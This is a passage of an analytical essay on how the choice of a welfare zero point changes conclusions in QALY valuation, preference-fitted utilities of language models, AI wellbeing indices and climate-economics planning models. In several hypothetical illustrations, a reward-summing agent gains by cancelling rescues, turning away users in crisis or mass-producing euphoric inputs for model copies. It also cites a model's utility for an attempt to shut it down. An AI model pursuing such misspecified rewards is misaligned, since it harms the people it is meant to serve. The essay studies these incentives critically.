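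These figures also rest on the assumption that death is bad to the extent that it deprives a person of future wellbeing. On another view, an infant's death matters less than that, because infants have only weak psychological connections to their later selves. Epicureans hold that death is not bad at all for the one who dies. Both views amount to multiplying the value of the added years by a factor from 0 to 1, which can shrink that value but can't change its sign. Raising the neutral point can change the sign.

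The neutral point also affects how much money a government should spend on wellbeing. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), labelled "not government policy", derives a price for a WELLBY from the official value of a year in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8. The paper cites a survey by Peasgood and colleagues in which people were indifferent between living and dying at around 2, but it assumes 1. A healthy year is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, and each WELLBY is worth about £10,000, which became the lower end of a recommended range of £10,000 to £16,000.

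The paper sets the zero point at 1 partly because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than the roughly 0.01% who kill themselves. This evidence is as indirect as Sidgwick's appeal to the dread of death.

The paper's method would value a WELLBY at £11,693 if N were 2 and at £23,386 if N were 5. The value of an added year at a life satisfaction of 8 stays the same by construction. An added year at 5 is worth about £40,000 when N is 1, £35,000 when N is 2, and nothing when N is 5. A higher N also makes every programme that raises wellbeing more valuable.

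### Health states worse than dead

The British calculation takes its value for a healthy year from the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. One year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and so do two years in a state valued at 0.5. Being dead is 0 by definition, but researchers still have to find out where each health state lies relative to 0.

The usual method is the time trade-off. A respondent compares ten years in a state of poor health with x years in full health, and the interviewer varies x until the two seem equally good. The state's value is x/10, so a person who finds six healthy years as good as ten years in pain values that state at 0.6. As *Time trade-off* explains, this task can produce only positive values, because nobody can live a negative number of years.

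For people who would prefer immediate death to ten years in the state, researchers use a different task. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes a common version, in which the respondent compares immediate death with 10 − x years in the state followed by x healthy years. If the two seem equally good, the ten years together must be worth 0. Writing v for the value of the state,

(10 − x)v + x = 0, so v = −x/(10 − x).

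Someone who needs eight healthy years to make up for two in a health state gives that state a value of −4. The Canadian interviewers varied these durations in steps of three months, so the lowest possible value was −9.75/0.25 = −39. No state can be worth more than 1, so a single very negative answer can outweigh many positive ones.

To limit such extreme scores, the Canadian researchers followed most earlier studies and replaced every negative value v with v/(1 − v), which cannot fall below −0.975 in their survey. Substituting the formula for v gives −x/10, so −4 becomes −0.8. The states stay in the same order, but the new values are inconsistent with respondents' answers. The respondent in the example considered two years in the state followed by eight healthy years no better than immediate death, but the new value makes those ten years worth 2 × (−0.8) + 8 = 6.4 QALYs.

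A newer method gives the respondent extra healthy years to trade. In *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off*, respondents who considered a state worse than dead compared t healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. The value is (t − 10)/10, so it can't fall below −1, the value for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten years in the state. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, using extra healthy years for every state led to inconsistent answers, so the current method uses them only for states worse than dead.

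Suppose the respondent who gave −4 is one of four, and the other three value the state at 0.5. The table shows how each method would score the same preferences.

| Method | This respondent's value | Five more years in the state, at that value | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | −4 | −20 QALYs | −0.625 |
| Replaced by v/(1 − v) | −0.8 | −4 QALYs | 0.175 |
| Extra healthy years | −1 | −5 QALYs | 0.125 |

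Bounding changes only the size of the harm for a single respondent, but it can also change the sign of an average across several people. An agent that used the mean from the original formula would treat prolonging life in this state as a harm, while one that used either of the other two means would treat it as a benefit.

Researchers disagree about how much the negative values mean. *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* reports doubts that the tasks for states better and worse than dead yield values on the same scale. Some studies also found that the average negative value hardly changes as health states get more severe. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, propose that this pattern comes from averaging only the negative values. For example, one person might value a severe state at −0.6 and another might value it slightly above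 0. For a worse state, their values might fall to −0.8 and −0.4. The average of the negative values is −0.6 for both states, even though both people rated the second state lower.

Another approach is to have people rate health states from 0 to 100 and rate "dead" on the same scale. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* gives the conversion:

(rating of the state − rating of dead) / (rating of full health − rating of dead).

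If full health is rated 100 and dead is rated 20, a state rated 30 gets a value of 0.125. If dead is rated 40, the same state gets −0.17, so prolonging life in that state counts as a harm instead of a benefit.

The disability-adjusted life year, which international health statistics often use, avoids negative values by treating death as the worst possible state. Plant and colleagues argue that this floor biases spending toward extending lives, because even a life of unrelenting torture can't score below death. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) allows negative values, so extending someone's life can count as bad even when it costs nothing and the person wants to live. They cite Bernfort and colleagues (2018), who found that 1.8% of a group of elderly Swedes had health conditions with negative QALY values, and that 45% of these people described themselves as happy or fairly happy. QALY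 values usually come from members of the public who imagine a condition, and the people who live with it may judge it differently.

### An illustration with a fixed budget

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent has $200,000 to spend and maximizes WELLBYs. Each $100,000 buys one of these:

- 20 rescues in region A, where each person rescued lives 40 more years at 6
- 20 rescues in region B, where each person rescued lives 40 more years at 3
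- therapy that raises the wellbeing of 400 people by 1 point for four years

Each region has only 20 people to rescue, but the agent can spend its whole budget on therapy. Rescuing all 20 people in A is worth 20 × 40 × (6 − N) = 800(6 − N) WELLBYs, and rescuing all 20 in B is worth 800(3 − N). Therapy is worth 1,600 per $100,000 whatever N is. The table uses four values of N from the surveys: the lowest estimate, the mean and the two highest.

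| Neutral point | Rescues in A | Rescues in B | Therapy, per $100,000 | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 4,352 | 1,952 | 1,600 | Rescues in A and B |
| 2.82 | 2,544 | 144 | 1,600 | Rescues in A, and therapy |
| 5.30 | 560 | −1,840 | 1,600 | Therapy only |
| 6.05 | −40 | −2,440 | 1,600 | Therapy only |

The agent stops paying for rescues in B once N passes 1, and for rescues in A once N passes 4. Counting the grief that rescues prevent would not change what the agent buys, though it would make the rescues in A slightly positive at 6.05. Plant and colleagues estimate this grief at 7 WELLBYs per death, or 140 for 20 rescues.

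If N is between 1 and 3, the agent still counts the rescues in B as good but has better uses for the money. If N is above 3 and the agent ignores grief, it would refuse to carry them out even for free. With N at 5.30, it would gain 1,840 WELLBYs by shutting down a rescue programme in B that somebody else pays for, more than it gains by spending $100,000 on therapy.

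## Utilities learned from comparisons, which have no zero of their own

Survey researchers can ask people directly where the neutral point lies on a scale. Machine learning researchers usually just ask a person or a language model which of two outcomes is better. They then give each outcome a number, its *utility*, chosen so that the numbers predict the answers. These utilities resemble the welfare levels in a utilitarian reward, but the answers don't determine which level should be zero.

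### Why any constant fits

Most researchers fit utilities with one of two formulas. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone picks x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = u(x) − u(y).

Equal utilities give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The Thurstone model instead lets each outcome's utility vary from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of picking x is then

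Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d.

Both formulas use only the difference between the two utilities, so adding 100 to every utility changes none of the predictions. If x and y have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the Thurstone model predicts that x wins 92% of the time, and it predicts the same with means of 101 and 100. But for an agent that adds up utilities, ten more copies of y add nothing to the total on the first scale and 1,000 on the second.

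More comparisons don't locate the zero, because each one adds information only about differences. Choices between gambles don't locate it either. If someone is indifferent between y for sure and a coin flip between x and z, then the utility of y is halfway between those of x and z, wherever the zero is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's general result that, under expected utility, two scales for the same preferences can differ by a positive factor and an added constant.

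### Where programmers set the constant

The utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, was an early attempt to teach language models about welfare using comparisons of this kind. It consists of pairs of short everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other for the person in it. The model learns to give each scenario a number and is graded on the share of new pairs it orders correctly. It could get a perfect score while giving every scenario, even the most painful, a positive number. This is harmless in a benchmark, but if a designer summed the numbers over people, the total would depend on an arbitrary zero point.

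Reward models also have no zero of their own. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score the behaviour of another AI system, which then trains on the scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used one to teach agents simulated robot movements and Atari games. They shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies. They also stopped agents from affecting the length of an episode, since the way an episode ended revealed information about the task. With the length fixed, adding a constant to every reward could not change which behaviour was best.

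OpenAI's later reward models for text set zero at the average score of human writing. In 2020, researchers training a model to summarize Reddit posts shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. OpenAI did the same in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using answers written by paid labellers. Both models wrote one response per prompt, so the shift didn't change which response was best. But a system that received such a score for every message would gain by prolonging a conversation while its messages scored above the average human answer, and by ending it once they scored below.

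*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which examines whether language models' preferences affect their behaviour, sets the constant when it fits the utilities. It fits a separate Thurstone model for each combination of language model and subject area, then centres the utilities at a mean of zero. Three of the subject areas consist entirely of rescues: one of people with a given religion, one of people from a given country, and one of animals of a given species. Unless all the rescues in an area have the same utility, centring puts some of them below zero. An agent whose reward was the sum of these utilities would lose reward by carrying out a rescue with below-average utility, even if the rescue had no downside.

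Centring also makes the zero depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose 150 outcomes have a mean utility of zero and a researcher adds 50 pleasant ones that average +0.8. The new mean is 50 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.2, so centring subtracts 0.2 from every outcome's utility, including those of the original 150.

### Language models' utilities over saved lives

Hendrycks also took part in a larger project at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models have consistent preferences about the state of the world. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The default procedure samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring those whose answers should be most informative. Each model answered each sampled question 20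 times, ten with the options in each order.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to random answers, the figure was 50.3%. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had a less than 1% chance of preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

Consistency of this kind establishes an order, but it doesn't make the sign of a utility meaningful. One figure gives five outcomes utilities of −0.76, −0.64, −0.49, 0.31 and 0.92. The outcomes are translating legal documents for three hours, receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000, stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and physicists discovering a new particle. Three of the utilities are negative, but at most two of the outcomes, the translation work and the shutdown attempt, seem unwelcome, so at least one outcome that seems welcome has a negative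 utility. Mazeika and colleagues state that shifting all the utilities by the same amount leaves the preferences unchanged.

In one of the project's best-known results, Mazeika and colleagues report that models would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. An exchange rate found by matching outcomes of equal utility doesn't depend on the zero. If saving two Norwegians and saving one Tanzanian both have a utility of 0.5, adding 100 to every utility raises both to 100.5, so they stay equal. The ratio of two utilities does depend on the zero. Utilities of 1 and 0.5 have a ratio of 2, but adding 1 to both reduces the ratio to 1.33.

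Critics disputed whether the question measured the value of lives. In the prompt, the two options "describe observations about the state of the world", and the question is "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model could therefore treat each option as news and compare the worlds that the news suggests. Learning that doctors in the United States saved someone from malaria is good news about that patient, but it is also evidence that malaria has become more common there. The model could then rank the news low without placing a low value on the patient's life. It could also rank the news below hearing nothing, in which case the rescue would have negative utility even with the zero set at "no news".

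Consistent answers can't settle whether a model is ranking outcomes or news, because it could rank either consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes a more relevant check, which measures whether utility rises with the number of people saved in each group. Saving more people is a better outcome, but news that more were saved may mean that more were in danger. Failing the check would therefore be a reason to suspect that a model is ranking news, though passing wouldn't rule that out. Even if a model is ranking outcomes and favours Tanzanians in a two-option question, it may not do so when it compares charities or gives military advice.

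### Scoring a model's own experiences

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same centre, asks models about conversations instead of states of the world. It aims to measure *functional wellbeing*, the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, and it takes no position on whether models are conscious. It reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad.

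The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the procedure in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). Ren and colleagues generated transcripts in more than 300 categories, including clerical chores, creative work and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. They gave a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They then fitted a Thurstone model to the answers. The project covered 56 models and included similar comparisons of images and audio clips.

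Ren and colleagues checked these utilities against other measures:

- *Self-reports.* The model rated each experience from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 for neither. The average correlation with the utilities was 0.47 across 42 models, and it was higher for more capable models.
- *A stop button.* The model could call a function that ended the conversation. Models tended to use it more when the predicted utility was low, but this link was much stronger in some models than in others.
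- *Internal activations.* For twelve models with public weights, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activations predicted 82.9% of its choices. The utilities fitted directly to the choices predicted 84.6%.

The published scores for 18 kinds of interaction come from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper. The highest is +2.30 for positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing news of getting into medical school. Jailbreak attempts score lowest, at −1.63, and conversations with a user in crisis score −1.34. The zero point falls between handling nonsensical input (−0.04) and legal and compliance tasks (+0.13).

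### Finding a zero by combining experiences

Choices between single experiences don't show where zero lies, but choices between combinations of experiences can. An experience should count as neutral if adding it to a bundle leaves the bundle's utility unchanged, and as negative if adding it lowers that utility. Williams notes that Ren and colleagues had models compare bundles of options, and that the results suggested the sizes of the utilities are meaningful, not just their order.

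Suppose a researcher fits utilities to experience A, to experience B and to the two together, all on one scale with an arbitrary zero, and gets 5, 3 and 6. Adding B to A raises the utility from 5 to 6, so B is worth +1. Adding A to B raises it from 3 to 6, so A is worth +3. Both results put the true zero at 2 on the fitted scale. In general, if values add up,

zero = u(A) + u(B) − u(A and B).

If the combination had a utility of 4 instead of 6, the zero would be at 4, and B would be worth −1. Adding 10 to every utility in the first example doesn't affect choices between single experiences, but it moves the zero up by 10, to 15 + 13 − 16 = 12. The experiences keep their signs because their utilities rise by the same amount as the zero.

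The formula assumes that experiences have the same value together as they do apart. A researcher can test this by combining many pairs, which should all give the same zero apart from noise. If combining A and B gives a zero of 2 but combining C and D gives 4, the values don't add up. The cruder test, which only checks whether B makes the bundle better or worse, requires a weaker assumption, that B is good in combination whenever it is good alone. Even this can fail, since a second joke may be tiresome after the first, and a dull chore may be a relief after an upsetting conversation.

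A greater danger is that the model averages the values in a bundle instead of adding them. Suppose A is worth +4 and B +1, measured from the correct zero. A model that averages gives the pair 2.5, which is less than A alone, so the test wrongly labels B as bad. The formula then puts the zero at 4 + 1 − 2.5 = 2.5, halfway between the two experiences. The test would in effect have replaced the total rule with the average rule, and the zero would depend on which experiences the researcher combined.

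People make this mistake when they look back on pain. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. By the bundle test, the extra 30 seconds of discomfort were a good experience. Ren and colleagues take their notion of *experienced utility*, the quality of an experience as someone lives through it, from Kahneman, but their main question also requires a judgement in retrospect.

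Some evidence suggests that language models add utilities, since some models' ratings of two tasks in a row correlate with the sum of their ratings of each task. But adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation is compatible with any zero point.

The correlation of 0.47 between choices and self-reports has the same limitation: the two measures partly agree on which experiences are better, but the correlation can't show whether a utility of 0 matches a self-report of 4. A model could rate all its experiences between 5 and 7, and those ratings could still correlate perfectly with utilities that are half negative. Comparing the zeros would require checking whether the same experiences fall on the negative side of both scales. The stop button could supply a third zero, at the utility where a model is as likely to leave as to stay. This point could shift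 with the instructions, because a model told to be helpful may stay in conversations that it rates as bad.

Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers found a clear boundary "for the most part", which suggests some exceptions. We can't tell from the published list whether the boundary is more than an average. The 18 scores have a mean of −0.005, so centring them would have put the line in the same place, between legal tasks and nonsensical input. This may be a coincidence, as the 18 are only a selection. A better test would use a list of only threats, insults and jailbreaks. Centring would still put some of these above zero, whereas all of them could fall below a zero that doesn't depend on the list.

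### An index that moves with the zero

The zero point makes it possible to compare models by how many of their experiences are bad. The Center for AI Safety's AI Wellbeing Index is the share of a fixed set of interactions that a model does not experience as "confidently negative". Grok 4.20 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest of the leading models tested, according to *New Research on AI Wellbeing* in the centre's newsletter. Smaller models usually scored higher than larger ones from the same family.

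An index like this can change a lot even when a model's preferences stay the same. The table applies a simplified version of the index to the 18 published categories, weighting them equally and ignoring uncertainty.

| Constant added to every score | Categories at or above zero | Share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 6 | 33% |
| −0.2 | 7 | 39% |
| 0 | 8 | 44% |
| +0.2 | 10 | 56% |
| +0.4 | 13 | 72% |

Every row has the same category order and predicted choices. Since each model needs its own zero, an error in one model's zero also changes its rank. Two models that made identical choices would have identical utilities, yet one would appear happier if the researchers set its zero 0.4 lower.

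The word "confidently" adds a second source of variation. If it means 95% certainty, two models can give an experience the same average score of −0.3 and still differ on whether it counts as negative. It counts for a model whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.1, because zero is three standard deviations away, but not for one with a standard deviation of 0.3, because zero is only one away. A less decisive model can therefore score higher on the index even if its average scores are no higher. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more decisive. This could explain part of the finding that they are less happy, though it would not rule out a real difference.

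The zero also matters when researchers try to make models happier. Ren and colleagues created *euphorics*, which are texts, images and other inputs optimized to win as many comparisons as possible. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, euphoric images raised the index from 79.3% to 96.3% and the average self-report from 5.3 to 6.5. If an image raised the utility of every conversation by the same amount, the model's choices between those conversations would not change. Only a measure with a fixed reference point, such as the zero or the labels on the self-report scale, could detect the improvement.

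### If the scores became a reward

Ren and colleagues present these scores as a way to measure and improve functional wellbeing, and they don't propose using them as a reward. But a designer could add the scores up and use the total as the reward for an agent that controls how many conversations a model has. The table shows how much 1,000 extra interactions of each kind would change that reward.

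| 1,000 extra interactions | Published scores | All scores 0.2 lower | All scores 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | +700 | +500 | +900 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +130 | −70 | +330 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −40 | −240 | +160 |
| User in crisis | −1,340 | −1,540 | −1,140 |

With the published zero, the agent gains by generating more legal work, whether or not anybody needs it. If every score were 0.2 lower, it would gain by turning legal work away, and if every score were 0.2 higher, it would gain even by sending the model nonsense. If the number of conversations were fixed, shifting the scores would not affect the agent's choices.

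Small shifts don't change the last row, where the agent gains by turning away people in crisis. It gains because the sum leaves out the users' welfare. A utilitarian reward would include the conversation's benefit to the person in crisis, which might easily outweigh a loss of 1.34 for the model. To compare them, the designer would need to put human and machine welfare on a common scale, with a zero for each.

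The agent would do even better by running many copies of a model and showing them euphoric images. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, optimization raised an image's score from about −2 to about +4.5, so shifting the zero point by a few tenths would not remove this incentive. Images optimized for one model don't work on others, so the agent would have to optimize new ones for each model it copied.

Ren and colleagues also made *dysphorics*, inputs that models strongly avoid, and warned against further research on them without broad support. The Posthumanist's opinion piece *When Will Enough Be Enough?* reports that they compensated the affected models with euphoric experiences at a multiple of five, using 2,000 hours of GPU time. This compensation assumes that good and bad experiences can cancel out, which also requires a zero point. If the euphorics were only less bad than the dysphorics, adding more of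 them would have increased the harm. The large gap between the scores of the two kinds of input makes this unlikely, if the scores measure welfare at all.

### What the zero would separate

Williams argues that the scores may not measure *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for whoever is in it. Williams sets aside whether the models are conscious and asks whether they have states that function like pleasure and pain. The measured states pass some minimal tests, since they vary in degree and respond systematically to events. But preferences, judgements or role-play could each produce the same results, and the zero would mean something different in each case.

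If the scores reflect preferences, the zero is the point at which a model is indifferent between having an interaction and not having it. That point may differ from the one where pleasure turns into displeasure. Someone with an addiction, for example, may badly want a drug but barely enjoy it. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, this zero might still be the right one, but a designer who cares about pleasure and pain would need a different one.

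The scores could also reflect what the model judges to be appropriate. Developers train models to refuse jailbreaks, so a model may rate them lowest because it has learned to class them as wrong. The same judgement could lead it to press the stop button, which would explain why the two measures agree. The zero would then separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. A score of −1.34 for a user in crisis would mean only that the model classes the situation as bad, much as a person can judge a distant disaster to be terrible without suffering from it.

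Role-play is harder to rule out. Asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. The zero would then belong to the character. Williams cites experiments by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found an internal direction that tracks a model's preferences between tasks and that changes when the model adopts another persona. Pushing activations along this direction changed the choices of Gemma-3-27B but not those of the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Some philosophers reply that the personas have the mental states. If so, one model could need several zeros, and an agent that summed welfare would have to decide how many individuals to count.

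Measurements of a model's internal activations have the same centring problem. Williams describes a study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing its activations on stories about each emotion with those on stories about the others. The main axis of variation among these directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But each direction is a difference from an average over other emotions, so the middle of the axis depends on which 171 emotions the researchers chose. The model also used the same directions for the emotions of its own character, users and people in stories, so they look more like concepts of emotion than the model's own feelings.

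A zero for valence should mark the point where an agent switches from seeking less of something to seeking more of it. Williams points out that the stop button tests only whether models seek less, because they had no matching way to prolong a good conversation. An experiment with euphoric images comes closer to testing both. In each round, a model chose among four unlabelled options that led to euphoric, good, poor or dysphoric images. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B picked the euphoric option in 82% of 100 rounds, against 25% by chance. These choices only rank the four kinds of image, because every option led to an image. Adding a blank option would show which images the model prefers to nothing, though not whether it enjoys them.

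There may also be no single zero. Williams notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale or two. If there are two, a conversation could be both rewarding and upsetting, scoring 3 for pleasure and 3 for displeasure. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, the same as for a conversation that scores 0 on both. The total rule would treat the two conversations alike, but a rule that gives extra weight to suffering would rank the mixed one lower.

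Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out valence in language models. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes three tests for when researchers may attribute such a state to a model. It also argues that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, which affects its behaviour. If so, a legal task could be above zero at the start of a conversation and below it after a user has rejected the model's work ten times, and a fixed score of +0.13 would not reflect the change.

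## Economic planning models with a changing population

Economists who compare long-run policies usually compute welfare from *consumption*, the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. The standard formula has a zero point, and the simplest version of the formula gives everyone a welfare level below zero.

### A formula that scores every life below zero

The formula is

u(c) = c^(1−s) / (1 − s),

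where c is one person's consumption and s, the *curvature*, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. With s = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Economists often choose values of s above 1. The denominator is then negative and the numerator positive, so u is negative at every level of consumption and approaches 0 only as consumption grows without limit. Economists imagine a "social planner" who picks the policy with the highest score. A planner who sums these scores over people does best with no people.

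With s = 2, the formula reduces to u = −1/c. Adding a constant of 0.5 gives 0.5 − 1/c, which is 0 when consumption is 2. This *break-even* consumption is the zero point expressed as an amount of consumption. Suppose the planner has 100 units of consumption to share equally and can choose how many people there are.

| People | Consumption each | Sum of −1/c | Sum of 0.5 − 1/c | Average of 0.5 − 1/c |
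|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 4 | −6.25 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 2 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | −100 | −50 | −0.50 |

Without the constant, the sum is highest in an empty world. With the constant, the sum is highest at 25 people and the average is highest at one. Each of the 25 scores 0.25, half the maximum possible score, so a planner who follows the total rule with fixed resources stops adding people well before lives become barely worth living. The table does not account for what people produce.

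The constant, like any change of zero point, matters only if a policy can change births or the chance of extinction. It can be left out of models where the population is fixed or grows at a rate no policy can change.

A common variant of the formula, (c^(1−s) − 1)/(1 − s), subtracts 1 in the numerator. Economists like this version because it approaches the logarithm of c as s approaches 1. The subtraction also sets break-even consumption at one unit, which is $1 a year if the data are in dollars and $1,000 a year if they are in thousands of dollars.

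### Estimating the constant from the value of a life

The usual way to choose the constant deliberately is to look at what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for a safety measure that prevents one death among them, the *value of a statistical life* is $10 million. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) divides this sum by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old might still live, to get $250,000 per year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

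To convert this into a constant k, set current American consumption to 1. With s = 2, a year of life is worth k − 1/c in utility, and one extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c². Dividing the first by the second, and then by c, gives the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v = kc − 1.

Since v is 6 at c = 1, k must be 7, and break-even consumption is one seventh of the American average. With other curvatures, the same evidence implies very different break-even levels.

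| Curvature (s) | Constant | Break-even consumption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 6 | about $100 |
| 2 | 7 | about $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | about $11,100 |

The payments show how much Americans value being alive at their current consumption. The formula extrapolates from this to people far poorer than anyone who supplied the evidence, and the result depends mostly on the choice of s. Using the same constant for births also assumes that a new life is worth as much as the continuation of an existing one.

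### Total and average rules in climate models

Climate economists rarely had to think about the constant. William Nordhaus's DICE model compares the cost of cutting carbon emissions now with the damage from warming later, and computes the carbon price that best balances the two. The modeller supplies a population projection, which no policy in the model can change.

In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) ran the 2013 version of DICE with two objectives. L is the number of people in each period, c is their average consumption, and ρ is the yearly discount rate.

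- Total rule: add up L × u(c) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ over all periods.
- Average rule: add up u(c) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ over all periods.

They compared the United Nations' high and low population projections, which assume half a child more or fewer per woman than the medium projection. Under the total rule, the best carbon price was 85% higher with the high projection than with the low one in 2025, and 120% higher in 2050. Under the average rule, the difference in 2025 was only 5%.

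The total rule multiplies each period's welfare by its population, so a growing population gives the future more weight. Scovronick and colleagues found that switching from the low to the high population projection had about the same effect as cutting the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, roughly the range climate economists argue over. Under the average rule, a larger population matters only because it emits more, and the extra emissions take decades to build up. Under both rules, a larger population lowered peak warming because the higher carbon price brought emissions to zero sooner.

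The two rules disagree here, despite the earlier point that they agree when the population is fixed, because Scovronick and colleagues average within each period and then give every period's average the same weight before discounting, however many people it covers. *Dynamic average utilitarianism* instead divides the discounted total across all periods by the discounted number of people across all periods. With a given population path, the divisor is the same for every climate policy, so this version recommends the same carbon price as the total rule. The gap between 85% and 5% therefore comes from one way of averaging over time that many people who favour averages could reject.

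The disagreement about population itself is harder to avoid. The low projection's score was 100.6% of the medium projection's under the average rule and 40.4% under the total rule. Scovronick and colleagues point out that some climate researchers recommend slowing population growth, but the models with a social objective all use the total rule, under which a smaller population counts as a large loss unless it brings benefits that DICE leaves out. The savings from a smaller population are larger under the total rule, at tens of billions of dollars a year in the near term, but the smaller population still ranks as much worse.

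How much worse depends on the zero point. The utility formula in DICE-2013 takes consumption in thousands of dollars and uses s = 1.45. It is the variant with the extra −1 in the numerator, which would put break-even at $1,000 a year, but the code then subtracts another 1 from the result. Solving

(c^(−0.45) − 1)/(−0.45) − 1 = 0

gives c = 3.7755, or about $3,775 a year. In the supplement by Scovronick and colleagues, this is the critical level that the default formula implies. They also calculated total welfare with other critical levels.

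| Critical level per year | High population | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| $730.50 | 25,763 | 17,894 | 12,719 |
| $3,775.50 (default) | 6,262 | 3,257 | 1,315 |
| $10,000 | −63 | −1,491 | −2,384 |

The best carbon price is the same in every row because, when the population is given, the critical level changes every price's total by the same amount. The ranking of the high and low projections is also the same in these three rows, but it reverses at a critical level of $43,915, roughly Britain's output per person at the time. At $10,000, all three totals are negative, so immediate extinction would rank above them if the planner could choose it and the program scored it 0.

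The supplement also lists a critical level of $0, for which the medium projection scores 534,410. The formula gives minus infinity at zero consumption, so a level of exactly $0 could not produce a finite total. The published figures fit a level of about $1 a year. Lowering the critical level from about $730 to $1 multiplies total welfare by 30, although the two incomes would look almost the same to people in a rich country.

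### Whether climate policy needs an answer

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote that the choice between total and average wellbeing "will make a great difference" to its conclusions. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) gives two reasons to doubt this.

Different rules may favour the same policy. If welfare rises with every further cut in emissions, total and average rules both favour eliminating emissions completely, even if they differ on how bad it would be to stop at 90%. Arrhenius and colleagues also describe a programme to educate young women in poor countries, which improves lives now, reduces warming, and leads some women to have fewer children. If the reduced threat from climate change adds more good lives in later centuries than lower fertility removes in this one, total and average welfare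 both rise.

Second, real policies involve populations of limited size, unlike the best-known paradoxes of population ethics. A planner could follow the total rule for every population that might ever exist and leave the ranking of larger ones open, which avoids endorsing the repugnant conclusion because that conclusion concerns populations with no upper limit. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that some rankings satisfy limited versions of several appealing principles that no ranking can satisfy in general.

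The second argument helps only people who already accept the total rule within the limits, as Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge. One of their limited principles is that adding people with positive welfare never makes things worse, which rules out both the average rule and any critical level above neutral. The limits may also be too loose to remove the paradox. One estimate is that the energy in the universe could support 10⁵⁸ simulated lives. With that as the upper limit on population, the total rule can still rank a crowd with very low welfare above 10⁵⁶ people whose lives are 100 times better.

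The best evidence against the first argument comes from the 2017 DICE runs, which Budolfson and Spears had helped to produce. In those runs, the best policy is to phase out emissions gradually, so the rules can differ on the pace. Under the total rule, emissions reach zero more than half a century later with the low population projection than with the high one. Dynamic averaging removes part of the disagreement, but the opposite verdicts on a smaller population remain. The education example avoids them only by assuming that the programme increases the number of future lives. DICE cannot test this assumption, because its population does not respond to the climate.

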